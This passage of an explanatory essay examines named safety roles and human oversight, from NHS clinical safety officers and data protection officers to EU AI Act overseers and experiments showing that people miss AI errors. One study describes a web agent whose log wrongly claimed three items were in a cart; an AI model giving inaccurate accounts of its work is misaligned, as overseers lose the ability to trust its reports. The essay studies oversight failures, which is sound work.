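England's health service already requires a named person and a safety case for software, which in some hospitals includes AI. This is the closest existing parallel to such requirements for AI systems in general. Two standards apply, both introduced in 2009 and last updated in 2018. DCB0129 covers the software's manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys it.

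Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior registered clinician trained in clinical risk. The officer oversees the search for hazards, the log of hazards found and actions taken, and the safety case. A manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each hospital has to write its own.

HSSIB describes a national testing programme which found that hospitals using the same manufacturer's prescribing software differed markedly in how many dangerous prescriptions the software caught, because they had configured and maintained it differently. The manufacturer could not have predicted those differences in its safety case.

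Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, investigated whether hospitals did this. They sent freedom-of-information requests to all 239 National Health Service (NHS) trusts and regional planning boards in England. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 could say how many systems they used. Those 178 reported 14,747 systems in total, counting a product once for each organisation that used it.

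Fewer organisations could provide details about safety cases, so the percentages come from between 8,536 and 9,292 systems:

| Safety cases on record | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Both manufacturer's and user's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| User's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The typical organisation had both documents for about a quarter of its systems, and sixteen organisations did not have both for any system. Thirteen had both for every system they used, including one with 50 systems, so compliance is possible.

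Oskrochi and colleagues directly counted 5,982 systems with no documented safety case and estimate, by extrapolation, that there are more than 10,000. The organisations reported on themselves and disagreed about what to count. One hospital trust listed three systems and another listed 1,115. A trust that counts only its main patient-records system will look much better than one that also lists every small app. Some missing documents probably exist in a supplier's files, and a system without a safety case may still be safe.

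However, the researchers did not check whether the safety cases were any good. They know some were lightly edited templates, or were copied from another organisation without regard to local conditions. The share of systems with two *useful* safety cases must be below 17.3%, but nobody knows how far below.

### The officers' time and training

In a second analysis of the replies, the researchers looked at how much time clinical safety officers had. The 163 organisations that answered this question averaged about one full-time officer each, according to BMJ Group, which published the work in August 2026. Hospital and ambulance trusts averaged 1.3 and planning boards 0.4. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* says these figures probably overstate real capacity, because most officers fit the work around other clinical duties.

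The average hospital trust reported 107 systems. With an average of 1.3 officers, each officer would cover about 82 systems and have less than three working days a year for each. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from somewhat different groups, and many systems need little attention. But three days is not long to examine a prescribing system, write a safety case, and revise it whenever the manufacturer changes the software.

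Trusts tend to have the manufacturer's safety case but not the one they must write themselves, as one reply shows. James Paget University Hospitals, which had the equivalent of one full-time officer, reported 29 systems with only the manufacturer's safety case and one with only the trust's own.

Eleven organisations gave the role to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse. A chief nurse has the standing to challenge other executives, which Oskrochi and colleagues consider essential, but has little time to look for hazards. The researchers estimate that officers typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of training. Officers do much of this training alone online.

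The extent of the officer's responsibility is also unclear. NHS England's specialists told HSSIB that the officer is accountable for "articulating the risk", and that the trust's executives then decide whether to go ahead. But NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a set of consultation questions, says that officers "provide clinical sign-off" that the technology is safe to use. If a patient is harmed, the executives could cite the officer's sign-off, and the officer could respond that the executives made the decision. Others in the health service told HSSIB that the division of responsibility was unclear.

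Nobody routinely checks whether trusts follow the standards. HSSIB found that trusts do not report their compliance to NHS England, and that there is no enforcement. Staff at NHS England thought the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, was responsible for this, but could not confirm it. HSSIB recommended that the Commission consider including the standards in its assessments.

### Revising the standards

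NHS England announced a review of both standards in December 2024. It held 11 focus groups in 2025 and a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The focus groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, but thought the standards covered AI poorly and organisations faced too few consequences for ignoring them.

NHS England explains that health bodies still only have to "have regard to" the 2018 versions, a weaker duty than the legal requirement to comply that Oskrochi and colleagues describe. Since July 2025, however, the government has been able to issue standards that health bodies must comply with, and since February 2026 it has been able to extend that duty to software suppliers. It will probably use these powers for the revised standards. The revision has some urgency because HSSIB reports that the existing standards notices will cease to be valid after July 2027.

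The consultation asked whether to keep the clinical safety officer at all, and whether experienced people who are not clinicians should do the job. This matters for AI because a doctor may recognise that a recommended dose is dangerous but not know how to test whether a model performs worse on patients unlike those in its training data. A software engineer may have the opposite problem. The consultation also asked about giving the officer a defined supporting role, which could put both kinds of knowledge in the same team. NHS England plans to publish a response before it changes the standards.

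### Is a bad safety case better than none?

Defenders of safety cases sometimes argue that even a poor one is worth having because it leaves a record that others can challenge. The Nimrod case gives this some support. BAE's staff had written down which hazards were open, so Haddon-Cave could establish what they knew and what they had failed to pass on. Without that record, he would have relied much more on people's memories.

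But he read it only after 14 people had died. To prevent an accident, someone has to challenge the safety case beforehand, and that person needs access to the document, enough knowledge to see its flaws, and the standing to delay the project. HSE's inspectors have all of these when they examine an offshore safety case. On the Nimrod, QinetiQ was paid to criticise the safety case but did not read the reports. For most hospital software, no outsider has to read the safety case.

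HSSIB describes how slowly a hazard can become known when each hospital keeps its own records. Some staff recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug that appears next to penicillin in alphabetical menus. Doctors then prescribed penicillin to people it could kill, and at least one patient died. A hospital pharmacist had reported the problem in 2019, but the national alert came in 2025.

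A bad safety case can also do harm. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The signed document then gives everyone else a reason to stop looking. Haddon-Cave considered the Nimrod safety case the best chance to prevent the accident. After 2005, anyone who worried about fuel leaks could be told that experts had already assessed them.

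The RAF had flown the Nimrod with the same hot pipe for decades without a safety case, and would probably have gone on doing so. It would therefore be going too far to say that the safety case caused the fire. The people who wrote it wasted money and an opportunity and falsely reassured others, but they did not create the hazard.

A bad safety case is probably better than none if a competent outsider must read it before anyone uses the system, since the outsider can send it back. If it is filed unread, it may well be worse than none. A hospital with no safety case for its prescribing software appears in Oskrochi and colleagues' figures as a gap, and someone may ask about it. If the hospital downloads a template, changes the name and has its officer sign it, it appears as fully assured, provided the manufacturer has done its part. If regulators start to penalise missing documents without reading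 the ones they receive, they will encourage hospitals to file templates like this, and the gaps will no longer show in the figures.

Oskrochi and colleagues propose a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety cases, and a way for hospitals to share their own. An officer with three days for a system could then start with the hazards other hospitals had found. Manufacturers might respond by writing blander documents, since competitors and injured patients' lawyers would also read them. Sharing the full hazard logs only among safety officers and regulators would reduce that temptation, and each safety case would still have some readers with a reason to find fault with it.

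## How a responsible role becomes a figurehead

Just as a hospital can meet a safety case requirement by signing a template without looking for hazards, an organisation can create a role that regulators or customers want to see and then carry on as before. Some do this deliberately, but probably more often a role created with good intentions loses its influence through ordinary decisions about budgets, staffing and reporting lines.

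### Appointed to satisfy outsiders

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations need approval as well as efficiency, and that they gain approval by adopting structures that governments, investors and the public regard as proper, such as a safety committee. If the structure would interfere with the work, managers can keep the two separate. The committee appears on the organisation chart, the work continues unchanged, and everyone avoids inspecting closely because an inspection would show that the committee doesn't affect the work.

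Lauren Edelman applied this idea to law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she studied how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but didn't spell out what an employer had to do. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which showed courts and regulators that they were trying. Researchers call this symbolic compliance when the visible effort replaces the result the law was meant to produce, though Edelman did not claim that every such office was ineffective. In later work on more than 1,000 federal court opinions, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly treated the existence of these offices and rules as evidence of fairness, often without asking whether they worked, so an employer could gain legal protection from an office that did very little.

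The energy company Enron shows how a named reviewer can lead a board to accept a bad arrangement. In 1999 its board let the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, run private partnerships that did business with Enron, so he stood to gain from deals that were bad for his employer. The directors agreed partly because the chief risk officer, Rick Buy, and the chief accounting officer would review every transaction. After Enron collapsed in 2001, a board committee led by William Powers found that Buy had understood his role more narrowly than the directors had reason to believe, and had not made sure that anyone examined the terms carefully. The directors might have refused permission if Buy had not been named as one of the safeguards.

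### Too little time

The largest body of evidence on how organisations treat such people concerns data protection officers. Since 2018, the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, has required public bodies, and companies that handle sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale, to appoint one. The officer advises the organisation, checks whether it follows the law and deals with the regulator. The organisation must give the officer enough resources and a direct line to top management. It may not tell officers how to do the job, or dismiss or punish them for doing it.

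Twenty-five members of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, investigated data protection officers for its *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024). They received 17,490 completed questionnaires, 15,108 from organisations and only 2,382 from the officers. Most of the published figures are averages or medians of national percentages, so a country with few responses counts as much as one with many.

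On average, about 69% of respondents in each country considered the officer's resources sufficient, with national figures ranging from 38% to 100%. The average was 91% in countries that surveyed only private organisations and 66% in those that surveyed only public ones. Public bodies nearly always have to appoint an officer, so this fits the idea that an organisation forced to create a post may underfund it, but public bodies also tend to have less money for everything.

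In the median country, fewer than half the officers worked full time in the role. A part-time officer may be adequate for a small charity, but regulators were concerned that some had too little time for the work. They had similar concerns about outside consultants who serve many clients. Each client can truthfully name an officer, even when that officer has hardly any time for them.

### Two jobs that conflict

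Equitable Life was a British insurer that sold pensions and savings policies. British law required every life insurer to have an appointed actuary, who checked that the company held enough money to pay what it owed policyholders and advised the board on how much it could afford to pay out. If the board ignored a serious warning, the actuary was expected to tell the regulator.

Roy Ranson became Equitable's appointed actuary in 1982 and also its chief executive in 1991, and he held both jobs until 1997. As chief executive he wanted generous bonuses, which attracted customers, but as actuary he had to say whether the company could afford them. An independent actuary who thought the bonuses were too high could have argued with the chief executive in front of the board, whereas Ranson would have had to object to bonuses he wanted himself.

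Lord Penrose, the Scottish judge who led the official inquiry, reported in 2004 that Equitable had for years told policyholders that their policies were worth more than the assets behind them. The other directors depended on Ranson for information and mostly lacked the training to challenge it. In July 2000 Equitable lost a court case over policies that guaranteed a minimum rate of pension, at a cost of about £1.5 billion. It had few reserves to absorb the loss and closed to new customers that December.

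The double role was only one cause of Equitable's failure. Equitable had started selling the guarantees in 1957, and separating the two jobs in 1997 did not save it. But in 2008 the Parliamentary Ombudsman found that regulators had committed maladministration by allowing one man to hold both jobs. By then, new rules had replaced the appointed actuary with two separate roles and barred the actuary who advises on bonuses from sitting on the board.

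Many data protection officers are in a milder version of Ranson's position. According to the EDPB, about 21% of respondents said that the officer helped to decide how the organisation used personal data, and about 36% said that the officer drafted or carried out its privacy risk assessments. By law, officers are supposed to criticise those decisions and assessments. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents said that the officer belonged to top management. That position gives officers influence but makes them more likely to be checking their own decisions. Moving them down the hierarchy would reduce both the conflict and the influence, which is why a direct line to top management matters so much.

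### Warnings that stop halfway up

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no instrument that showed whether they were shut.

Captains in the same fleet had asked for a warning light for the doors. One suggested it in a 1985 memo, which went round the company's managers on shore. One manager replied by asking whether the captains also needed an indicator to tell them that the crewman in charge of the doors was awake and sober. The official inquiry, led by Mr Justice Sheen, found that the company fitted lights to its other ships within days of the disaster.

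Warnings can disappear in this way without anyone being malicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that serious warnings must pass through three managers, each of whom forwards four out of five and settles the rest alone. Only about half will reach the top. The losses are also unlikely to be random, since managers have the most reason to hold back warnings that reflect badly on their own departments.

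The International Maritime Organization responded to the *Herald* and other disasters with the International Safety Management Code, which became compulsory from 1998. The code requires every shipping company to name a "designated person" ashore who has direct access to the highest level of management. This person monitors the safety of each ship and makes sure that it gets enough resources and support from shore. Captains could call the designated person if a manager mocked their request.

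Data protection officers have a similar legal right, but about 17% of respondents to the EDPB survey said that nobody expected the officer to report to top management. In four countries the figure was at least 30%. The most common answer was once or twice a year, which is enough for a general review but rather slow for a warning. The question was about regular reports, so some of these officers may still be able to reach the chief executive about urgent matters.

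### The designated person for *El Faro*

The 40-year-old cargo ship *El Faro* left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on 29 September 2015 and sailed into Hurricane Joaquin. It lost power, flooded and sank on 1 October, and all 33 people aboard died. The ship's operator, TOTE Services, had a designated person, as the code required.

He also had a full-time job as manager of safety and operations. The NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) lists his duties, including drug and alcohol policy, safety procedures, staff training, internal audits, accident reports, emergency drills, and permits for welding. He was responsible for 14 active ships and 10 inactive ones, and had to be available at any hour. A 40-hour week would have given him less than three hours for each active ship, even if he had spent no time on the inactive ones. TOTE considered hiring an assistant but reallocated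 some duties to other staff instead. The NTSB described him as "overwhelmed with other duties".

His deputy in the role, a more senior director, spent 85% of his time on new ships the company was having built, and his job description did not mention deputising. CBS News reports that TOTE had also failed to replace someone in a safety management position.

On paper, the designated person could go straight to TOTE's president, although in his ordinary job he reported to a director several levels below the president. The crew's access to him was worse. TOTE had posted his number around the ship, but the only ship's telephone the crew could use was on the bridge, and a sailor would have needed the captain's permission to use it, even to report concerns about the captain's judgement. Crew members could carry their own phones and had an online reporting tool, but ordinary mobile phones had no signal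 where the ship sank.

Nobody on shore was following *El Faro* or Hurricane Joaquin. The designated person had done better in August. He sent a safety alert to the whole fleet when Hurricane Danny approached, and during Tropical Storm Erika he asked the ship's captain for a detailed plan and daily updates. The captain took a longer, safer route around Erika. For Joaquin, the designated person sent no alert and requested no plan. The managers said the August storms had worried them because they threatened the company's port terminals, which Joaquin did not. The captain mentioned the hurricane in his midday report on 30 September, and nobody questioned him about it. His next conversation with the designated person was an emergency call at about seven the following morning, less than an hour before the ship sank.

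It is uncertain whether an attentive designated person would have saved the ship. The US Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017) calls the captain's decision to sail so close to the hurricane "by far the most prominent" factor. Two of his officers had suggested changing course, and he dismissed both suggestions. He might have dismissed a call from shore too, or taken it more seriously because it did not come from a subordinate. He had announced his detour around Erika himself, so the detour does not prove that questions from shore changed his mind.

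The company's choices are easier to judge. A former designated person told investigators that TOTE had deliberately stopped helping captains plan for heavy weather. TOTE's managers disputed that a reorganisation in 2012 and 2013 had weakened support from shore, and a former captain said he could still discuss the ship with someone. But the NTSB surveyed nine companies with similar ships or routes, and all nine gave their captains a weather-routing service. The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy* reports that TOTE had not identified heavy weather as a risk in its safety management system. The designated person was overworked, but he had also left an important gap, because writing safety procedures was part of his job.

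Maritime regulators created the role so that warnings from ships would reach company management. At TOTE, the person in the role waited for calls. Only the captain could call freely, and he didn't think he was in danger until it was too late.

### Empty chairs and short stays

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April, and her successor, Kim Olson, started at the end of December. The bank had more than $200 billion in assets, far above the level at which American law requires such an officer. Interest rates rose sharply during the gap and reduced the value of the bonds the bank owned. Depositors panicked the following March, and the bank failed.

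The vacancy probably mattered less than it seems. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that the bank had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. It had ignored its limits for years under one risk officer and might have done the same under another. But the long vacancy does show that the bank could operate without a risk officer, whereas it would presumably have replaced a head of sales sooner.

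Rapid turnover has a similar effect even when the post is never empty. A new officer needs months to learn which problems are serious and which managers exaggerate. Anyone who dislikes an officer's recommendation can agree to consider it and wait for the officer to leave. The successor inherits a list of open issues without the arguments behind them. British banks have to write handover notes for this reason, although the successor still has to earn colleagues' trust.

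### Duties without powers

Duties tend to accumulate faster than powers because an organisation can easily add to someone's duties, but can give them a budget or a veto only by taking something from someone else.

In 1996 Congress required large US government agencies to have chief information officers, who would answer for how their agencies bought and ran computer systems. Much of the money for these systems stayed with the agencies' bureaus, which had their own technical staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly found that chief information officers had limited control over this spending, so they could be called to explain the failure of a project they had no power to cancel.

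A 2014 law gave federal chief information officers a formal role in approving technology budgets and contracts. Four years later, the GAO found that none of 24 major agencies had policies that fully set out the officer's role as the law required. Agency heads still had to transfer the power Congress had granted from the officials who were using it.

Data protection officers may be the next to become figureheads. The EDPB expects some of them to take on new roles under recent European laws on digital services and AI. In the median country, just under half of the officers who had a budget managed it themselves.

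### What legal protection achieved

Few data protection officers seem to be dismissed for doing their jobs. The share of survey respondents who reported that an officer had been dismissed or punished ranged from zero to 4.35%, depending on the country. Legal protection may be part of the reason, but the survey had no comparison group of unprotected officers. It also relied mostly on employers to report their own misconduct, and dismissed officers were unlikely to have taken part. The low figures may also reflect officers who never object to anything and so give their employers no reason to punish them.

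The law was less successful at preventing quieter kinds of interference:

| In the median country | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The officer receives instructions on how to do the job | 13.8% |
| The organisation always consults the officer on data protection issues | 22.5% |
| The officer always has enough information | 41.9% |
| The organisation always records why it rejected the officer's advice | 34.6% |

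The law forbids an organisation from giving the officer instructions and requires it to consult them. But an organisation rarely needs to sack an inconvenient officer, because a manager can simply stop inviting them to meetings. A dismissal leaves a dated letter and gives the officer a reason to sue, while a court could not easily identify this kind of exclusion.

About 40% of officers said that they always had enough information, whereas 55% of organisations said that their officers did. Most regulators surveyed only one of these groups, so part of the gap may reflect differences between countries. Yet 85% of officers said that their organisation followed their advice well or very well, which makes it hard to argue that most of them are figureheads. Organisations may follow officers' advice when they ask for it but leave them out of other decisions.

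Enforcement has been patchy. Regulators can fine an organisation up to €10 million, or 2% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaking the rules on these officers. Ten of the regulators had taken some action before the survey. The Dutch regulator had never brought a case solely over an officer's weak position, though it had counted this against organisations it was fining for something else.

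### Can a weak role grow?

A weak post may still be worth creating, because the person in it can gain influence. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formula-based budgeting system for show, while officials kept dividing the money as they liked. To keep up appearances, the agency had to hire people who could run the system. The newcomers believed in it, their numbers grew, and eventually the agency began to actually budget by formula.

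In *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two British banks over several years. The risk managers' influence depended heavily on whether they could build tools, such as regular reports and forecasts, that other managers found useful in making decisions. Formal authority mattered less than one might expect. An officer can start building such tools without anyone's permission, but only with enough time to do more than sign forms.

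England's National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' records, had no legal powers when the government created the post in 2014. The first holder, Dame Fiona Caldicott, was a respected psychiatrist who had worked on the subject for almost two decades. In July 2016, on the day she published a critical review, the government closed care.data, a scheme to pool records from family doctors. The following year she told a London hospital that it had used an inappropriate legal basis to give 1.6 million patients' records to the AI company DeepMind. Parliament put the post into law in 2018, and health bodies must now take account of the Guardian's guidance.

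These examples make a reasonable case for patience, but they are probably unusual, because researchers are more likely to notice posts that grow than posts that stay weak for twenty years. Unlike a compliance officer halfway up a company, Caldicott also had a public platform and a reputation that did not depend on the people she criticised. A weak post can also do harm while everyone waits for it to become stronger, if managers take more risks because they believe someone is checking, as some banks may have done after appointing risk officers.

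If a post is gaining influence, there should be some sign of it from year to year, such as a larger budget, earlier involvement in projects or a decision in the officer's favor. If no such sign has appeared after two or three years, waiting longer is unlikely to help.

### Signs to look for

An outsider can learn a good deal about a role without reading its job description, by asking whether the officer has ever refused anything and how long they have held the post. No single answer is conclusive. An officer who has never refused anything may be so well respected that colleagues fix problems before asking for approval, in which case the officer should be able to name projects that changed. A long tenure, such as Ranson's 15 years as Equitable's actuary, can mean that the person is experienced or that they have never troubled anyone.

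| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| What has this person refused, delayed or changed? | They can give a recent example, and colleagues confirm it | Nobody can think of one |
| Who can overrule them? | Someone more senior, who must give written reasons | The manager whose project they are questioning |
| What do they see? | Original test results and incident reports, and staff can contact them privately | Summaries by the team they are supposed to check |
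| How long do they stay? | Long enough to see problems through, with a proper handover | A series of short stays, or months with nobody in the post |
| What else do they do? | Little that competes for their time or that they would have to check themselves | They run the activity, or have several other jobs |

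## Named people in organisations that use AI

The EU's AI Act is an ambitious attempt to stop AI overseers from becoming figureheads, because it covers what overseers must have as well as what they must do. But the Act depends on overseers noticing when an AI system has gone wrong, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

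Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that scores loan applicants. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. A bank would not comply if it chose a clerk who isn't allowed to reject the system's recommendations. But the Act does not specify how much training or time is enough, and the deployer does not have to publish the overseer's name. Fines for breaking Article 26 fall on the deployer rather than the overseer.

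*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out a mismatch between the two articles. The Act makes providers responsible for helping overseers stay aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the machine, but this bias arises at the deployer, which chooses the overseers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a bank from giving one person too many cases.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Nobody will therefore be able to judge their effects for some time.

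### The case against requiring an overseer

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he argues that these policies fail in two ways. First, people often cannot do what the policies ask, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Second, requiring oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, and can blame that person when the decision is wrong.

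Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The first part of his argument has much more evidence behind it than the second, because experimenters can count the errors that overseers miss, but it is harder to know how many bad systems governments would have rejected if they could not have promised to put a human in charge. An overseer who catches even a quarter of a system's errors is an improvement if the agency would have bought the system anyway, but the public may be worse off if the promise of an overseer persuaded the agency to buy it.

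### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if the car made a mistake.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off when the computer was driving. It had also programmed its own software to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. In practice, Uber was relying on Vasquez to brake in an emergency.

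The safety driver could have steered or braked at any time, but she had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively, and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had cameras in the cars but rarely reviewed the recordings, and its self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager.

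In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of Elish's moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death and did not. However, people are known to be bad at the job Uber gave her, watching a road for hours while a computer drove well almost all the time. Uber could have put a second person in the car, checked the recordings or left the emergency braking on. The person nearest a failure can take more than their share of the blame even when they were partly at fault.

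### Ninety-six seconds

Most overseers work at a desk, and they lack time more than anything else. Suppose a reviewer has to approve 300 AI decisions in an eight-hour day. That allows 96 seconds for each, with no breaks and no time to ask anyone a question. If 30 of the cases deserve ten minutes each, those take five hours, which leaves 40 seconds for each of the other 270.

The reviewer therefore has to choose which cases to examine closely, and people do not naturally work that way. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI that graded tests started by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the results. They only later thought of looking first at unusual answers, scores of zero or full marks, and students whom the AI might have failed unfairly.

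Before appointing anyone, a manager can calculate how much time a reviewer will have for each case. If it is too little, such as 40 seconds, more training will not help, and the organisation needs more reviewers, fewer cases or a good method of choosing which ones to check.

### What overseers miss

People miss errors in work that looks good, even when they have plenty of time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. Two of the agent's programs were correct, two failed an automatic check, and two contained a mistake that the check did not detect. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

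In the first round, people fixed the hidden mistake in 10 of 36 tasks, or 28%. In the second round, after seeing how their first three programs had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35, or 51%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

People who were better at Python caught more of the mistakes, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. The groups were small, but an employer who wants a competent overseer should probably look for knowledge of the work rather than experience with AI agents.

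People who fixed the mistake spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Part of the difference must be a result of finding the mistake, because repairing it took time. Still, at 10.8 minutes each, a reviewer could complete only about 44 of these tasks in eight hours, even though each program was a single function.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that does tasks on the web. In the first, one participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart contained two. For the last study, the researchers designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but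 their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

In a larger experiment on discrimination, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, of the European Commission's research centre, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. They report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. In this experiment, making the AI fairer was more effective against bias than relying on people to correct it.

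HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar result from the University of Washington, where people chose three of five job candidates after seeing a simulated AI's recommendations. When the recommendations favoured one race, so did people's choices. Bias fell by 13%, a fairly small improvement, when people first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations.

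Effort also affects whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. Many offices likewise let staff approve with one click but make them fill in a form to object.

### Fewer choices and less responsibility

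Software can also make an overseer's job easier by ruling out bad options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. They showed 274 people ten short videos of a simulated delivery drone. In each video, the drone had a problem, such as a failing battery, and the person had seven seconds to choose what to do. Everyone saw six possible actions, but for some groups an AI greyed out all but four, two or one of them.

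People with only one option decided faster and saved more drones. That was almost guaranteed, because the AI was simulated and always left the right action available in the first nine videos. Having two or four options was not clearly better than having six. People with one option could refuse it, but they did so only 22 times in about 700 decisions.

In the tenth video, the drone crashed whatever anyone did. People who had been given a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They did not hold the system's developer more responsible, so some of the felt responsibility disappeared.

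The other groups' answers are more worrying. People in these groups could not have saved the drone either, but they felt more responsible for losing it because they had chosen between several useless actions. An organisation could exploit this by giving its overseers choices that make no difference, and the overseers might accept the blame without complaint. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

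*Give Me a Choice* (2024), which covers the same experiment, reports that people with only one option also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six, and that the gap grew over the ten rounds. They were no less motivated, though the session was short. The paper also mentions a case study of loan officers who could only enter an applicant's details and pass on the AI's decision. Some began changing the details to get the decision they wanted. This gave them back some authority, but nobody supervising them would have known about it.

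### When oversight helps

Oversight works better when overseers know the subject and the task is part of their real job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Many of the others paid online participants to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The hiring and banking professionals in the European experiment are an important exception, since they did know their field.

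In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could compare the score with other information about the family, which a reviewer who sees only the AI's output cannot do.

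*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, fits this explanation. It found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI at the task and to worsen them when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight laws because, as AI systems improve, fewer overseers will be better than the system they oversee.

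A system that directs attention to where it is most useful can help even a reviewer with 300 cases. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI did this by sending low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and by marking suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading. The trial compared two ways of using radiologists, so it does not show how much they added to the AI. Some of the extra cancers might also never have caused harm.

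Recent failures also seem to keep people alert. In the programming experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous program had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The numbers are small, but vigilance seems to fade quickly. Airport X-ray software counters this by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans of real bags. An organisation that uses AI could similarly insert known errors into a reviewer's queue. This would also show how many errors the reviewer catches, which few organisations could otherwise find out. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, argues that the law should require such tests.

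Overseers also need to see that their work has an effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. Most of the comments had no effect, because the course used them to update the assistant only once. A new interface let tutors choose which conversations to read and share them with one another. This made the work more interesting and less lonely, but the tutors still had no assurance that anyone was acting on their comments.

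### Chief AI officers in the US government

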